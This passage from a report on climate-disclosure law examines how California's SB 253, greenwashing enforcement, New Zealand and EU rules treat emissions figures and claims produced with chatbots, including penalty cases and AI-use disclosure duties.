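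The third company also used the chatbot's number, but its sustainability manager knew that the mill ran a blast furnace and suspected that 0.7 was too low. She left it in because it helped the company meet its target, which is not good faith. If she had reported the figure with a clear warning that the factor might not fit, the company would have a better argument, since readers would have known about the doubt.

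These are predictions, because no court or regulator appears to have applied the provision yet, and the statute doesn't define "reasonable basis". It is unclear, for example, whether a company must already have that basis when it publishes the figure. American advertising law uses the same phrase, and under the Federal Trade Commission's 1984 policy on advertising claims a company must have its evidence before it publishes. If CARB read SB 253 the same way, the second company couldn't defend its figure by asking the chatbot for a justification afterwards.

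It is also unclear how much of a disclosure has to be reasonable. An inventory may combine thousands of factors, and the text doesn't settle whether a company loses its protection over one pasted number if the rest are sound. It also doesn't specify whose knowledge counts when an employee knows a reference is invented but the executive who approves the report doesn't. Companies that buy an AI tool most need to know whether the seller's test results are enough or they have to test the tool on their own purchases. CARB's *Corporate Disclosure of Climate Data* says the regulator is still writing the rules for 2027 and later years, which could answer some of these questions.

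The protection doesn't cover Scope 1 and 2 emissions, so a company that used a chatbot's wrong emission factor for its own boilers could face a penalty, although CARB would have to consider any good-faith efforts to comply. The protection also applies only to penalties under SB 253, so it wouldn't stop a lawsuit under consumer or securities law. Such lawsuits may be the greater risk, since the maximum penalty of $500,000 is at most 0.05% of the revenue of any company that SB 253 covers.

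### Penalties for greenwashing

Authorities that pursue greenwashing ask whether a claim was true and whether the company had evidence for it, regardless of whether an employee, an agency or a language model wrote it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal applied this principle to Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812.

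Penalties for false green claims can be far larger.

| Company | Who imposed the penalty | Amount | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard Investments Australia | Federal Court of Australia, September 2024 | A$12.9 million | It screened a bond fund against ethical criteria. The screening missed about 74% of the fund by value. |
| Active Super, an Australian pension fund | Federal Court of Australia, March 2025 | A$10.5 million | It had eliminated investments in areas such as gambling, coal mining and oil tar sands. It still held some. |
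| DWS, Deutsche Bank's fund manager | Frankfurt public prosecutors, April 2025 | €25 million | It was a leader in sustainable investing, which was part of its "DNA". The prosecutors found that this didn't match reality. |
| Shein's European operator | Italian competition authority, August 2025 | €1 million | Vague green claims, including a target of cutting emissions by 25% by 2030. Its emissions had risen in 2023 and 2024. |

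None of these authorities attributed the claims to AI. Vanguard's statements predate ChatGPT, as do many by Active Super and DWS. Only the Shein case concerned a company's own emissions, and the authority objected to a target and vague wording rather than a wrong emission factor.

The Australian cases differ most clearly from SB 253 in how they treat good faith. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which brought both cases, didn't have to prove that the companies meant to mislead anyone. Good faith can reduce an Australian penalty, but it doesn't make a misleading claim lawful. Vanguard still paid A$12.9 million after finding the problem and reporting it to the regulator itself.

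If all three steel buyers advertised that emissions from their steel had fallen by 65%, all three claims would be false, though the first company's records might reduce its penalty. The result is less clear for a company that publishes 350 tonnes and labels it as an estimate based on industry averages, since a reader might reasonably expect such a figure to be rough.

Statements about the future, such as the plan to replace 40 diesel vans by 2028, need support too. Australian law treats a prediction or promise as misleading if the company had no reasonable grounds for it, and the company must produce evidence of those grounds. The company would have no such evidence for a vague plan that a model added to fill out a paragraph.

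Greenwashing law is therefore stricter than SB 253, but it is seldom applied to a single emissions figure. In the Vanguard case, anyone with the fund's list of holdings could compare it with the promised screening. To prove that 0.7 was wrong, a regulator would need the invoice, the factor and information from the mill, and it would first need a reason to ask for them.

### New Zealand

New Zealand made climate statements mandatory in 2023 for large listed companies, banks, insurers and fund managers. Its Financial Markets Authority (FMA) reviewed 62 statements from the second year and found that emissions disclosures had improved, but it wanted companies to improve the outside assurance of those emissions (Financial Markets Authority's *Climate disclosures improving, but sharper focus needed on physical risks and impacts* (2026)). The FMA describes its approach as educative and constructive.

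The FMA didn't request the underlying records for these reviews, according to Altiorem's *Climate-related disclosures*. It could therefore check whether a statement was complete and clear, but not whether a total relied on a recycled-steel emissions factor. The law firm Chapman Tripp's *Climate-related disclosures* (2026) reports that a company remains responsible for what it discloses even when it hires outside providers to analyse physical climate risks. The FMA would presumably also hold a company responsible for disclosures produced with an AI tool.

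Many New Zealand companies haven't yet published the figures that are hardest to get right. The rules let new reporters defer some requirements, and *The Big Picture*, a guide to climate reporting, lists Scope 3 emissions, the assurance of those emissions and expected financial impacts among the items that can be deferred for an extra year. B2B News cites an analysis of 123 listed companies by the McGuinness Institute, a think tank. Of the 88 that made climate disclosures in their 2024 annual reports, only four made them in full, and the other 84 used 417 deferrals, about five each. These deferrals are legal and don't indicate errors, but they mean the review of Scope 3 figures has hardly begun.

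The government is also reducing the number of businesses that must report. It has decided to raise the threshold for listed companies to NZ$1 billion in market value and to exempt investment funds and health and life insurers. That would leave about 67 of the original 164 businesses, according to the New Zealand Government's *Commonsense change to insurance reporting* (2026). In July 2026 Chapman Tripp expected parliament to pass the bill needed for these changes before the general election. The bill would also end directors' automatic liability for certain breaches. In the meantime, the FMA has promised not to act against companies that are about to leave the regime.

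### The European Union

The EU has narrowed its reporting duty even more. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive was meant to cover about 50,000 companies. In 2025 the EU postponed the duty by two years for companies that hadn't started reporting, and in early 2026 it limited the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in annual turnover. The new limits apply to financial years from 2027, but member states may exempt the companies they exclude from reporting for 2025 and 2026 as well. The EU kept the requirement for limited assurance but dropped the planned move to reasonable assurance.

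One of the changes now lets companies with up to 1,000 employees refuse a large customer's request for sustainability information that goes beyond a voluntary standard. This spares small suppliers some long questionnaires, but it may lead to more estimates, because a customer who can't get a product's footprint from its supplier has to use an average or a model's estimate.

Companies that no longer have to report must still follow the rules on green claims, which have become stricter. Since 27 September 2026, an EU directive on consumer protection has banned generic claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the company can show recognised excellent environmental performance. It also bans claims that a product is climate neutral because the company bought carbon offsets. These rules cover marketing to consumers, so they would apply to generic claims that a model writes for a package or an advertisement,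 but generally not to those in a report to investors.

### Disclosure of AI use

No regulator appears to require companies to disclose that they used AI to prepare an emissions report. SB 253 doesn't mention AI, and the British guidance on AI in audits concerns the auditors' own tools. B2B News advises boards to document which passages AI drafted.

The EU's AI Act comes closest. Since August 2026, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest has had to disclose that AI generated it. A sustainability report might count as such a text, though this is untested. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, and almost any company could claim both for its annual report. The exception doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, so the Auckland students' light editing, which left ChatGPT's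 greenwashing in place, might have been enough to qualify.

The GHG Protocol's rule that companies describe the sources of their emission factors may be more useful, because SB 253 makes the protocol's standards binding on the companies it covers. If a company got a factor only from a chatbot, it would have to say so to describe the source honestly, and "industry-average factors" would be misleading. Nobody seems to have enforced the requirement in this way.

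A general label such as "prepared with the help of AI" would help readers less, and it could soon appear on most reports as more companies use AI for reporting. Companies also have a reason to keep such labels vague, because participants in Brune and Hinsberger's experiment rated fully automated reports as less credible. A reader judging the steel figure needs to know that the 0.7 came from a chatbot, which a label on the cover wouldn't show.
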